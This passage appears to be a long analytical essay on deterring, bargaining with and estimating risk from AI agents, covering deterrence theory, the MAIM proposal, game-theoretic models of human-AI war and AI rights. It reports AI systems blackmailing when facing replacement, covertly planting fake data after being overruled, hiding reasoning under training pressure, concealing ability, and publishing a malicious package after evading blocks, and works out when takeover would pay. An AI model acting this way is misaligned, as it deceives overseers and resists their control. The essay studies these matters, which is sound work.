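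Trager and Zagorcheva also consider the groups around the most committed killers. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist movement in the southern Philippines that had local political aims and therefore something to lose. They argue that governments can deter such a group from cooperating with al-Qaida, and may even pressure it into supplying intelligence about al-Qaida's operatives. Attacking the Front along with al-Qaida would have given the two a common interest. In terms of the sum, a government that attacks every group reduces the value of holding back for all of them.

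An AI agent also depends on people, at least for now. It runs on someone's computers, and it may need accounts, money, or people to do physical work. The owners of those computers and the people who might take its money can go to prison, so threatening them could cut off an agent that ignores every threat to itself, provided they know they are dealing with an AI agent. That is harder for them to know when the agent invents human identities, as one did in the British tests.

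Denial can work where punishment fails. Darnell describes denial in counter-terrorism as including making attacks too difficult to be worth attempting and convincing terrorists that the state will not make concessions. Suppose a bomber who doesn't fear death values a peaceful campaign at 10 and sees a 50% chance that an attack will gain him 100. The attack is worth 50 to him, and no threat of punishment changes that, so he attacks. If guards and barriers cut the chance to 5%, the attack is worth only 5 and he chooses the campaign. If the state had also banned peaceful campaigning, the barriers would not have been enough, because the attack would still have been his best option.

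The same reasoning supports giving AI agents an acceptable way to fail. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping safely when they can't complete a task. If an agent gets no reward for stopping, even a slim chance of cheating successfully is worth taking. A modest reward for stopping can outweigh that chance without any threat from the developer.

Barriers also work against an attacker who never weighs consequences. This is a great advantage with AI agents, because nobody has to settle what goes on inside them. But a blocked agent tries something else. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, before Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it tried to use credentials for a payment service and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When these attempts failed, it found a disposable email provider that the software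 library had not blocked.

Software can also try again with little effort. Suppose four barriers each stop 70% of attempts. An intruder gets past all four 0.8% of the time, which is good protection against a burglar if the police arrest him after his first failure. An agent that can make a hundred independent attempts gets through at least once about 56% of the time. Denial therefore depends on someone noticing the failed attempts. OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes, which limits the number of attempts even if the agent doesn't fear punishment.

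### Arguments over deterring AI systems

Generous, Cook and Pruet doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI outside human control. They argue that such a system is unlikely to share the incentives that make people avoid punishment. Economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once the system can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

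Generous and colleagues describe the system as self-preserving, which weakens their argument about incentives, because a system that acts to preserve itself should take threats to its existence into account. Their argument about force is stronger: nobody may be able to carry out such a threat. This depends on how far the system has spread, so it applies to a future AI and not to an agent confined to its developer's computers. They offer no experiment on either point. They propose closer monitoring, better secrecy about defences, and teams with resources in place before an AI escapes, none of which requires the AI to respond to threats.

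In *Hard AI Crime*, the legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) take nearly the opposite view. They consider a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. Nobody can fairly be punished, since the designer took care and the machine can't be guilty. They argue that people can still deter the machine, because it takes criminal sanctions into account as costs. Economists have long modelled criminals as people who compare the gain from a crime with the expected penalty. Nerantzi and Sartor think AI has made this theoretical person real, as a *machina economica*.

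Suppose a trading agent can gain 100 by manipulating a market, and its designers have made it subtract 2,000 for every detected violation. If it expects a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 200, which exceeds the gain, so it trades honestly. If it finds a method with only a 4% chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to 80, and manipulation is worth 20. The penalty therefore also gives the agent a reason to look for methods that are harder to detect.

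A more basic difficulty is that an agent takes a penalty into account only if training has made it do so, and a misaligned goal means that training has already gone wrong. If developers could reliably train an agent to respect penalties, they could presumably train it to respect the law. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law describes a project to build an "AI deterrence formula" into agents before anyone uses them. This may be useful for a trading program with a known objective, but it does not solve the problem for an agent whose actual objective is unknown, because the formula could fail for the same reason that the rest of the agent's training failed.

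Lemieux and Abouzeid examined the incidents of 2026 and concluded that none showed classical deterrence, in which an offender anticipates a penalty. The consequences of the agents' actions fell on developers and victims, not on the agents. This is the only one of the three positions based on observed behaviour, but the record could hardly have shown deterrence, because it consists of cases where agents misbehaved. An agent that held back because of a threat would have left no incident to report, and Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their data contain no such cases.

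Something close to deterrence may also have occurred in July. The agents held back from simply handing in their flags because they expected a grader to fail them for cheating. This resembles deterrence by denial more than deterrence by punishment, since they did not expect any further penalty. The expectation of failing also made things worse by giving them a reason to break into Hugging Face.

### Hiding instead of stopping

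Criminologists use the term *restrictive deterrence* for cases where the threat of punishment changes how people offend without stopping them. Drug dealers who learn to recognise undercover officers are an example. Lemieux and Abouzeid find two parallels in AI training. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, penalising models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning led them to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving. Anthropic found that one line of its models became harder to monitor after several training runs had exposed the models' reasoning to pressure from grading.

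An AI agent that observes defences and changes its behaviour in response is an *adaptive hazard*. Nuclear states also adapt, by burying missiles and sending submarines to sea, but although they hide their weapons, they usually don't hide that they are adversaries. If a model learns to write harmless-looking reasoning, people lose the evidence they need to decide whether to threaten it at all.

Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend keeping the signals that developers penalise separate from those they monitor. A company could leave an agent's written reasoning out of its grading and use it only to detect problems. It would then have to resist training away what it finds there, which is hard when the reasoning reveals a fault in a product it wants to release.

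### Models facing replacement

The best-known tests of how models react to a threat come from Anthropic. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues put 16 models into simulated companies where they faced replacement, and some of them chose blackmail or leaked confidential information. Many people took this as evidence of a survival instinct, but the design of the test matters more for deterrence. Replacement was part of the scenario and not a penalty for misconduct, so the models had no assurance that behaving well would avert it. The deterrence calculation predicts that a threat without that assurance may provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

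A proper test of deterrence would make the threat conditional. Researchers could tell a model that it will be replaced only if it is caught cheating, then vary the chance of detection and see whether cheating falls as that chance rises. They would also need a control in which the model expects to be replaced whatever it does. If the model cheated equally often in every case, the threat would have no deterrent effect.

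When Anthropic recreated the attack by Claude Opus 4.7, adding signs that the attack was unauthorised made the model attack significantly less often. The signs contained no threat, so this looks more like obedience to a rule than fear of a penalty. That is encouraging, because such obedience doesn't depend on investigators or punishment. But the result also suggests that the model was never very committed to the attack, and a system with a strong misaligned goal might ignore the same signs.

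Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers, though they consider the direction of the effect ambiguous. If this result holds up, the prospect of being watched made the model less candid, and a deterrer who relies on confessions would learn less by announcing that he is listening.

Newer models do not behave consistently in invented scenarios either. In a July 2026 follow-up by Lynch and other researchers, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 transfer from investors in some runs and warned the investors in others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that it treated as removing a model's consent. After people overruled it, it planted dummy data to make the experiment appear to have worked, covertly in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the 20, it mentioned in its reasoning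 that it might be being tested. Awareness of a possible test did not reliably deter it, but a model that treats a situation as fictional has little reason to avoid the consequences.

Researchers cannot easily infer a model's real dispositions from such role-play. A language model can continue a story about a cornered employee without having a lasting tendency to blackmail people, and researchers often revise their scenarios until a particular model misbehaves. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore warn against reading the percentages as rates of misconduct in ordinary use. The tests show that a model can produce the behaviour in some circumstances.

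But role-play can cause harm when the model has real tools. Mythos 5's package affected the owners of the computers that installed it in the same way whether the model was disposed to attack or was playing an attacker. The distinction matters for deterrence, because a model playing a character may follow the story instead of responding to incentives.

### Punishing the people who build them

Threats work much better on people than on AI agents, and most serious proposals for deterrence in AI target people. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) concede that punishing an AI system could have some deterrent benefit, but they reject it because it would require radical changes to the law and might have significant drawbacks. They prefer modest changes to criminal law for people and wider civil liability. The Max Planck project also reserves punishment for people who fail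 to build a compliance mechanism into their agents or who delegate to them carelessly.

A company meets nearly all the conditions for deterrence. It has an address, employs lawyers who read the law, and values money that a court can take. It can also stay in business if it behaves well. But a court can take no more than the company has. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm's expected loss is only $5 billion, 1% of its value. A firm that considers only its own losses will spend far too little on preventing the worst cases, which account for most of the expected harm.

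Liability also deters people only from taking risks they recognise. A threat of prosecution might have made the OpenAI staff on call in June more careful in general, but it could not have deterred them from a decision they did not know they were making.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments can threaten each other's AI projects as well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. The paper is concerned with *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals have reason to stop a state from building one, because that state might dominate them if it controlled the system or destroy them if it lost control.

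"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of actions that rivals could take. It starts with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training so that the finished model performs poorly. Rivals could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, physical attacks on the buildings, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state that expects such attacks should see less point in racing ahead. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends making the ladder clear to everyone, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them.

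Their most important trigger is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state that started an intelligence recursion at full speed would very probably lose control of it. Threats that kept states from starting one would prevent some misaligned systems from being built, even if no AI system could understand those threats.

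Despite its name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on disabling a project before it is finished, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial. It also does not require identifying a culprit, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible.

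Critics have found weaknesses at almost every step of the proposal. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that represents only its author's views, compares the proposal with conditions for successful deterrence. Its main objection is that rivals have no clear line to monitor. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A general improvement in programming ability might also bring a model closer to automated research without anyone intending it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but the essay points out that this is circular if states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

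The essay also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises the essay's author had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly.

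The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues raise another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up a project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage. Suppose a project would bring a gain of 100 and costs 4 to attempt. If sabotage stops it nine times in ten, its expected value is still 0.1 × 100 − 4 = 6, so the state goes ahead. Holding back is better only if sabotage succeeds more than 96% of the time. If winning would also spare the state an otherwise certain defeat worth −100, that threshold rises to 98%. Rivals could strengthen deterrence by threatening other targets, but they would then be relying on punishment again, with its danger of a wider war. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war over advanced AI as a catastrophic risk.

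Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Protecting a project from sabotage takes money that would otherwise speed it up, and spending that money reveals the state's intentions. Rivals can also push developers toward safer methods by directing threats at the riskiest ones. To the objection that MAIM lacks a clear red line, they respond that vague threats often work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, though the effects of a cyberattack, such as a power cut, are much easier to notice than the point at which research no longer needs people.

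Lonergan thinks that states will find it easier to deter particular uses of military AI than to deter its development, because a government can't make a clear threat about a capability that nobody can yet describe. She sees more promise in threats to the energy, chips and buildings that AI development requires. MIRI's essay reaches a similar conclusion and recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres. Inspectors can count chips and see buildings, but drawing the line there would delay some of the benefits of AI along with the dangers.

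In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to slow American development. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack American projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but separating them helps readers see where they disagree. Someone who thinks China would almost never attack data centres on American soil should arrive at a much lower number, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

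Even if the chance were much higher, MAIM would restrain governments and companies that are deciding whether to build an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish states, whose intentions others can constrain, from terrorists, who are less predictable and whose capabilities others must therefore limit. An AI system that has escaped control is like the terrorists in this respect. Rivals might still stop it by bombing the data centre where it runs, if it runs nowhere else. This would be force rather than deterrence, because it would work equally well on a system that had no information about the threat.

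A threat against builders can also make an escape more dangerous. If a government discovers that it has lost control of a system and expects its rivals to attack as soon as they find out, it has a reason to keep quiet and try to fix the problem alone, even if the rivals could help by blocking the system's access to their networks. To remove that reason, the rivals would have to promise in advance not to attack a state that reports an accident, and the state would have to believe them.

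## Could humans and AI systems settle instead of fight?

A promise not to attack is unreliable if whoever makes it would gain by breaking it. This is true between governments, and would be true between people and an AI system with a misaligned goal. But most conflicts of interest never lead to war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used this observation to build a *bargaining model of war* that explains why wars happen anyway. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the model to AI and concludes that the usual reasons for peace may be missing.

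### What a settlement saves

Suppose A and B compete for a pot of resources worth 1. In a war, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys a share d. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Each side accepts any settlement that gives it at least that much, so A's share can lie anywhere from

p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

These settlements form the *bargaining range*, which has width d. If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A's chance of victory is instead 0.9, it runs from 0.72 to 0.92. B then gets only a small share, but both sides still prefer settling to fighting.

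Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. The agents of 2026 don't qualify, since none is known to have a lasting goal of its own. Future systems might qualify without a government, for example as many copies acting together or as scattered systems fighting a guerrilla war inside a human state.

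### Disagreeing about who would win

The model predicts peace only if the two sides roughly agree on p, A's chance of victory. Suppose A puts p at 0.7 and B puts it at 0.4. If war destroys a fifth of the pot, A expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting and B expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These add up to 1.04, but the pot is worth only 1, so no deal can satisfy both. If war destroys that much, the range of deals both would accept disappears once A's estimate of p exceeds B's by more than 0.25.

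Generals can estimate a human enemy's strength by counting its tanks and studying its last war. For an AI system they would have test scores, and nobody knows how to convert those into a chance of victory. Goldstein adds that humans and AI systems have never fought a war, that much of one might take place on computer networks, and that biological weapons would not harm software. Training also produces strategies that developers can't identify by reading the code.

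These difficulties alone would not prevent a deal, since both sides could be equally unsure. But Goldstein gives reasons to expect their estimates to differ. An AI system may analyse evidence very differently from people. Officials who think a machine can never be more than a tool may be certain they would win and see no reason to offer it anything. Each side also has an incentive to bluff, and bluffing works better when the other side can't check.

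An AI system might also have reason to look weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a case in which people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. A system in this model hides its ability if it expects to gain more by continuing to run than it loses by hiding. Well-aligned systems do the same if they value continuing, so discovering that a system had hidden its ability would not show that it was hostile. But if a system is hostile, people who underestimate it will offer it too little to settle.

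### Growing stronger after the deal

A *commitment problem* arises when both sides prefer a deal to fighting but cannot trust each other to keep it. It can cause a war even when they agree on who would win.

Suppose humans have a 70% chance of winning a war against AI today but will later have only a 20% chance. Having everything today is worth 1, and the later period counts three times as much, so the two periods together are worth 4. If war destroys a fifth of this and the winner keeps the rest, fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.24 to humans. Under peace, the AI system could let humans have everything today, but it would later concede at most 36% of that period's value, because it could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% by fighting then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.36 × 3 = 2.08 to humans, less than fighting now.

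Both sides would do better than by fighting now if the AI system promised humans half of the later pot and kept its word. Humans would get 2.5 in total and the system 1.5, compared with the 0.96 it can expect from war now. But once the later period arrived, the system could get 0.64 of the pot by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.5. Humans can foresee this and attack early, and the system can foresee their attack and strike first. Peace would be possible if the shift in power were smaller. If the human chance of victory fell only to 0.5, peace could be worth as much as 2.8 to humans.

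Historians since Thucydides have used this logic to explain wars. He blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason. Goldstein expects AI to bring larger and faster shifts in power because more data and computing power make models predictably better, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. He cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents can often keep renegotiating if power shifts gradually, but a sudden jump leaves them no time to do so.

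Some of the things humans and AI systems would bargain over are themselves sources of power. Letting an AI system improve itself would leave people weaker in the next dispute, and accepting an off-switch would weaken the system. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage, so any division of the territory affected who would win the next war.

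Mohseni finds that an AI system able to bind itself to future terms could keep people from halting AI development when both sides would do better if it continued. Any device for binding the system would have to hold even if the system later outthinks the device's designers. People would also get better terms by building the device early, while they can still threaten to halt development.

### Limits that both sides can see

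If war did break out, the two sides might still want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. So restraint is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too.

Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can form this expectation without talking if they have a *focal point*, an option that stands out so clearly that each expects the other to choose it. A coastline is a good place to stop an advance because any line further inland would be arbitrary. "No nuclear weapons" works the same way, whereas under "no large bombs" the enemies would argue about what counts as large.

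Such limits work best when each side has something similar that the other can spare. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed aiming at Soviet forces instead of cities, to give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American cities. Goldstein points out that an AI system may have no cities, borders or civilians, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, where attacking them could kill many people. Even the simplest rule of restraint, answering in kind, requires some idea of what would be equivalent to an attack on a city.

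He suggests creating the missing similarities. Designers could separate civilian from military AI, and governments could publish a list pairing each human city with a group of computers they would destroy if AI systems destroyed that city. Governments could even give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica. This would give both sides a border to respect. But it is also the kind of concession that shifts power, because it would give the AI systems a secure base.

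### Peace through property and contracts

Goldstein also recommends trade, since a war would cut both sides off from future gains. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops this idea into a legal proposal. The proposal starts from a game in which humans and AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

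| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever one side does, the other gets more by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes both sides into it. A misaligned system that expects its owner to replace it has a reason to resist, and the state would help the owner enforce property rights over the system.

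A legal right not to be deleted might bring peace between humans and AI systems, but that peace would be fragile. In a version of the game with this right, humans can exploit AI systems but not destroy them. A system gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. If exploitation left it with 900 instead of 1,500, it would fight. The system would also have to trust people to keep respecting the right as its abilities grew. And if people became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

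Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A single contract promising peace would be useless, since a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it. But many small contracts could make peace more valuable than conquest. An AI system might provide a cure for a disease in exchange for computing power to pursue its own goals. People could still have something to sell even when AI is better at every job, because an AI system's time may be too valuable to spend on less valuable work. Owning property would also give AI systems something to lose, so courts could deter them with fines.

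Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side (an invented figure). Peace is then worth more than the 5,000 a side gets by attacking a peaceful partner. However, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade therefore makes peace possible in the game, but with these numbers, peace is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to keep it.

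### Who is playing, and how often?

A two-player, one-round game leaves out much that would matter. The human player would at first be a particular company, which would keep most of the benefit of shutting down a misaligned system while everyone shared the risk of retaliation. That company may fear a competitor more than its own model. There may also be several AI systems with different goals, although Salib and Goldstein reply that copies with the same goal could act as one player.

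The payoffs also depend on how much each side needs the other. An AI system that relies on people to run power stations and replace broken chips would lose a great deal by destroying them. If a successful attack were worth only 2,500 to it instead of 5,000, it would prefer peace with people who left it alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

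In a repeated game, players can punish betrayal in the next round, which can sustain cooperation even without legal rights. An attack that permanently disables one side leaves no next round, so a single-round game is a fair model of the attack itself. It is a worse model of the years before an attack, when a company might give a system slightly more freedom, watch what it does, and decide whether to give it more.

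*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. It argues that human rights conflict all the time, that legal systems have procedures for balancing them, and that a shutdown procedure could be at least as safe if AI systems had rights as it is when they are property. This answers the legal worry, but a system that expected to lose its case would still have a reason to resist before the hearing.

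### When takeover pays

Salib and Goldstein assume that an attack is profitable. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when this would be true for a system that people may shut down. The system earns one unit of reward per time step, values each later step at a fraction g of the one before, and faces a chance s of shutdown at every step. It can seize control once and for all at a cost. Takeover pays if it costs less than

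g/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − s))

If g is 0.99 and s is 1%, control is worth 99 and cooperation about 50.25, so the system gains by taking over if it loses less than 48.75 in doing so. For a less patient system, with g at 0.9 and s at 10%, that limit is only about 3.74.

Saklakov then adds a human player who knows what the system stands to gain. A peaceful equilibrium is possible only if the system would lose by attempting a takeover. Otherwise, people have reason to shut it down first. People would have to know that the system would lose, however, and Saklakov argues that checking a complex system's incentives may take an impossible amount of computation.

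The conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded half the time and failure left the system with nothing, the attempt would be worth 49.5 before subtracting any losses from the conflict. That is less than the 50.25 from cooperating, so even this very patient system would not attack. Lowering the chance of shutdown also makes takeover less attractive. If takeover is certain to succeed and the chance of shutdown is 0.1% per step, takeover is better than cooperating only if the losses are below about 8. If the chance of shutdown is zero, takeover is never better. But people who promised never to shut a system down would give up their main protection against having misjudged it.

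### When AI no longer needs us

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something to sell. Mohseni argues that they may not always have it, and that even a peaceful deal could leave them worse off than before AI. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed. If an AI system can outbid people for land and energy, people may accept a bad deal because having no deal would be worse.

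In his model, a system that doesn't care about people gives up at most as much as their cooperation adds to its output. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need a fifth of all resources to live as well as before. If the system could produce 70% of its output without them, it would offer up to 30% of the resources for their help, so a deal that leaves them as well off as before is possible. If it could produce 90% alone, it would offer at most 10%, which is too little. If people could also threaten to destroy 15% of its potential output, it would concede up to 25%. But it would then be giving them resources only to avoid harm, and would do better if they did not exist.

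This weakens the argument that people will always have something to sell. Their work may retain some value, but it has to earn them enough to live well. They also have to avoid underbidding each other, because a system that can buy the same help from several groups will pay each of them very little. Mohseni points to American horses and mules, whose numbers collapsed after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, without anyone having to fight them.

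Salib and Goldstein exclude systems powerful enough to reliably overcome humanity, so Mohseni's result doesn't refute their argument about the period before such systems exist. But the result suggests that this period could end, which affects the bargain from the start. If both sides know when trade will stop being useful, people have a reason to attack before then. The gains from trade have to outweigh that reason, and uncertainty about the date would help keep the peace.

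*Against Coercion* (2026) defends rights even for AI far more capable than people. It proposes that such a system own its weights and the computers it runs on, and argues that the system would respect this arrangement because it would need protection from other AI systems as well as from humans. That is a good reason for AI systems to respect each other's property but a weaker one for them to respect ours, since they could form a similar arrangement without us. Mohseni similarly argues that once people have no leverage, enforcing the laws that protect them depends either on another AI system that cares about them or on something built into the system itself, and both are forms of alignment.

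He assumes in his model, without proof, that AI depends less on people as it becomes more capable. New jobs that only people can do might keep appearing. He also accepts that people would lose nothing if a system could get everything it wanted without taking what they have. That would be good luck, though, not the result of a bargain.

### What the nuclear powers had

The nuclear powers could expect a war to be so destructive that almost any settlement would be better. If a war would destroy at least half of what the two sides are fighting over, some way of dividing it would be at least as good as fighting for both, even if each is certain it would win. An AI system might not face the same loss, because a war that ruined farms and cities could leave intact whatever its goal required. For now, though, a system would have more to lose, because it would need working power stations and chip factories.

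Power also shifted more slowly in the Cold War. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, during which some Americans called for preventive war, as one would expect from the commitment problem. The Soviet Union needed about two more decades to reach rough parity. By then each side could retaliate after being attacked, so a few hundred extra missiles changed little. AI companies release more capable models every few months, and nobody knows whether the balance between people and AI would stabilize in the same way.

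American and Soviet leaders had long experience of each other through their alliance against Germany, embassies, spies and, from 1963, a direct communications link. They still misread each other badly, as Soviet leaders did during Able Archer in 1983, so familiarity gave only partial protection. People may have to learn how each new AI model behaves from scratch, because it can behave differently from its predecessor. Unlike Cold War intelligence services, developers can run a model thousands of times and read its written reasoning, though it may behave differently if it recognises a test.

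The two superpowers were also similar enough for each to understand what the other feared losing. That is much harder to understand about an AI system whose goal nobody knows. The superpowers could agree to limit missile launchers partly because satellites could count silos, but copies of an AI model are much harder to count.

Unlike Sparta, people can slow their potential opponent's growth without a war, because they supply the computers and decide whether to train a more capable model. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI abilities. In the earlier example, a cap that kept the human chance of victory at 0.5 would have made peace the better choice.

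But a cap would have to cover every developer, and governments would have to trust each other to keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains why such trust is difficult. A country such as the United States might sincerely promise not to exploit a decisive lead in AI, but the lead would shield it from many of the consequences of breaking that promise. Its rivals might also doubt that its intentions would stay good once it had that much power.

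## Which parts of a nuclear risk estimate carry over to AI

Governments deciding whether to cap AI development would like to know how likely a catastrophe is without the cap. They may look to nuclear risk for a number, because people have been estimating it for decades. The probability, causal structure and distribution of harm in a nuclear estimate may not carry over equally well to AI.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

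No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Statisticians have a standard way of turning such a record into an upper limit on the risk. If a nuclear attack has the same probability p every year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this record a 5% chance is approximately

3/n

For the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the upper limit on the annual risk is 3/81, or about 3.7%. The confidence level is 95% because a higher risk would have produced such a long quiet period less than one time in twenty. Starting the count in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, raises the limit only to 3.9%.

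The record sets no lower limit, since a risk of zero would also fit it. The calculation also assumes a constant risk. Suppose the risk was 50% in 1962 and 0.5% in every other year. The average is then about 1.1%, well below the upper limit, and the chance of no attack in all 81 years is about one in three. But 1.1% is about double the risk in a calm year and far below the risk in another year like 1962.

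A constant risk fits the record of wars between states in general surprisingly well. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked whether the small number of large wars since 1945 reflects a real change. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) describes his test. He kept the dates of 95 historical wars and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. Of these simulated histories, 62% contained a period at least as long and as quiet as 1940 to 2003, when only five wars killed more than 26,625 soldiers each. The quiet would have to last about another hundred years to be convincing evidence of a change. Clauset concedes that the test is weak because the data contain few large wars.

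No similar record exists for AI. Suppose there have been two years without a catastrophe since companies began selling AI agents widely. The approximation 3/n does not work for such a short period, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 78% a year, which rules out very little.

Counting runs of an agent instead of years makes the risk look smaller. A million runs without a catastrophe limit the risk to about three in a million per run. But if companies then carry out a billion runs a year, that limit allows about 3,000 catastrophes a year. Runs by copies of one model are also not independent, and the count has to start again whenever a company releases a new model.

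The nuclear record could still be evidence about how people handle dangerous technology, since they have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years without destroying themselves. That is some reason for hope, but how much of it applies to AI depends on whether the things that prevented a nuclear war would also prevent an AI catastrophe.

### The fault tree, node by node

An ordinary nuclear launch chain stops if everyone in it does nothing, so a mistaken launch requires an officer to pass on a false alarm. An AI agent that a company has deployed keeps working if nobody intervenes, so the fault tree for an AI disaster must replace such human actions with omissions, in which someone misses or dismisses a real alarm.

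| Nuclear condition | Counterpart for an AI agent | What happens to the node | Data for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons stand ready | The agent can reach systems whose failure would kill many people | Changes, because the agent may extend its own access | Some, from tests and access records |
| A crisis is under way | Developers are in a hurry and check less | Survives | Almost none |
| A sensor gives a false alarm | An agent starts on a harmful course nobody asked for | Changes, because the fault may be in the goal | Some, from incidents and tests |
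| Officers pass the alarm on | Monitors miss or dismiss the behaviour | Changes from an action to an omission | A few cases |
| Leaders order a launch | None | Disappears | None |
| A crew carries out the order | People whose help the agent needs go along with it | Changes, because the agent may choose whom to ask or need nobody | A few cases |
| The first attack grows into a full-scale war | People notice the agent but can't stop it | Changes | None for a large disaster |
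| None | The agent tries another route after a failure | New | Some, from incidents |

Of the parts of a nuclear estimate that don't carry over to AI, the leaders' decision whether to launch affects the result most. In the earlier hypothetical example, leaders' restraint made a launch fifty times less likely. An analyst can't apply that reduction to AI, because no one in the AI case faces the same choice.

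The remaining conditions give a yearly rate of

a × r × [u + (1 − u) × f]

Here a is the number of times a year that an agent starts on a seriously harmful course, r is the chance that it can reach systems whose failure would kill many people, u is the chance that people don't notice in time, and f is the chance that they can't stop it if they do notice. If a is 10, r is 0.001, u is 0.2 and f is 0.1, the rate is 10 × 0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.0028 a year, or about one catastrophe in 360 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good values to replace them.

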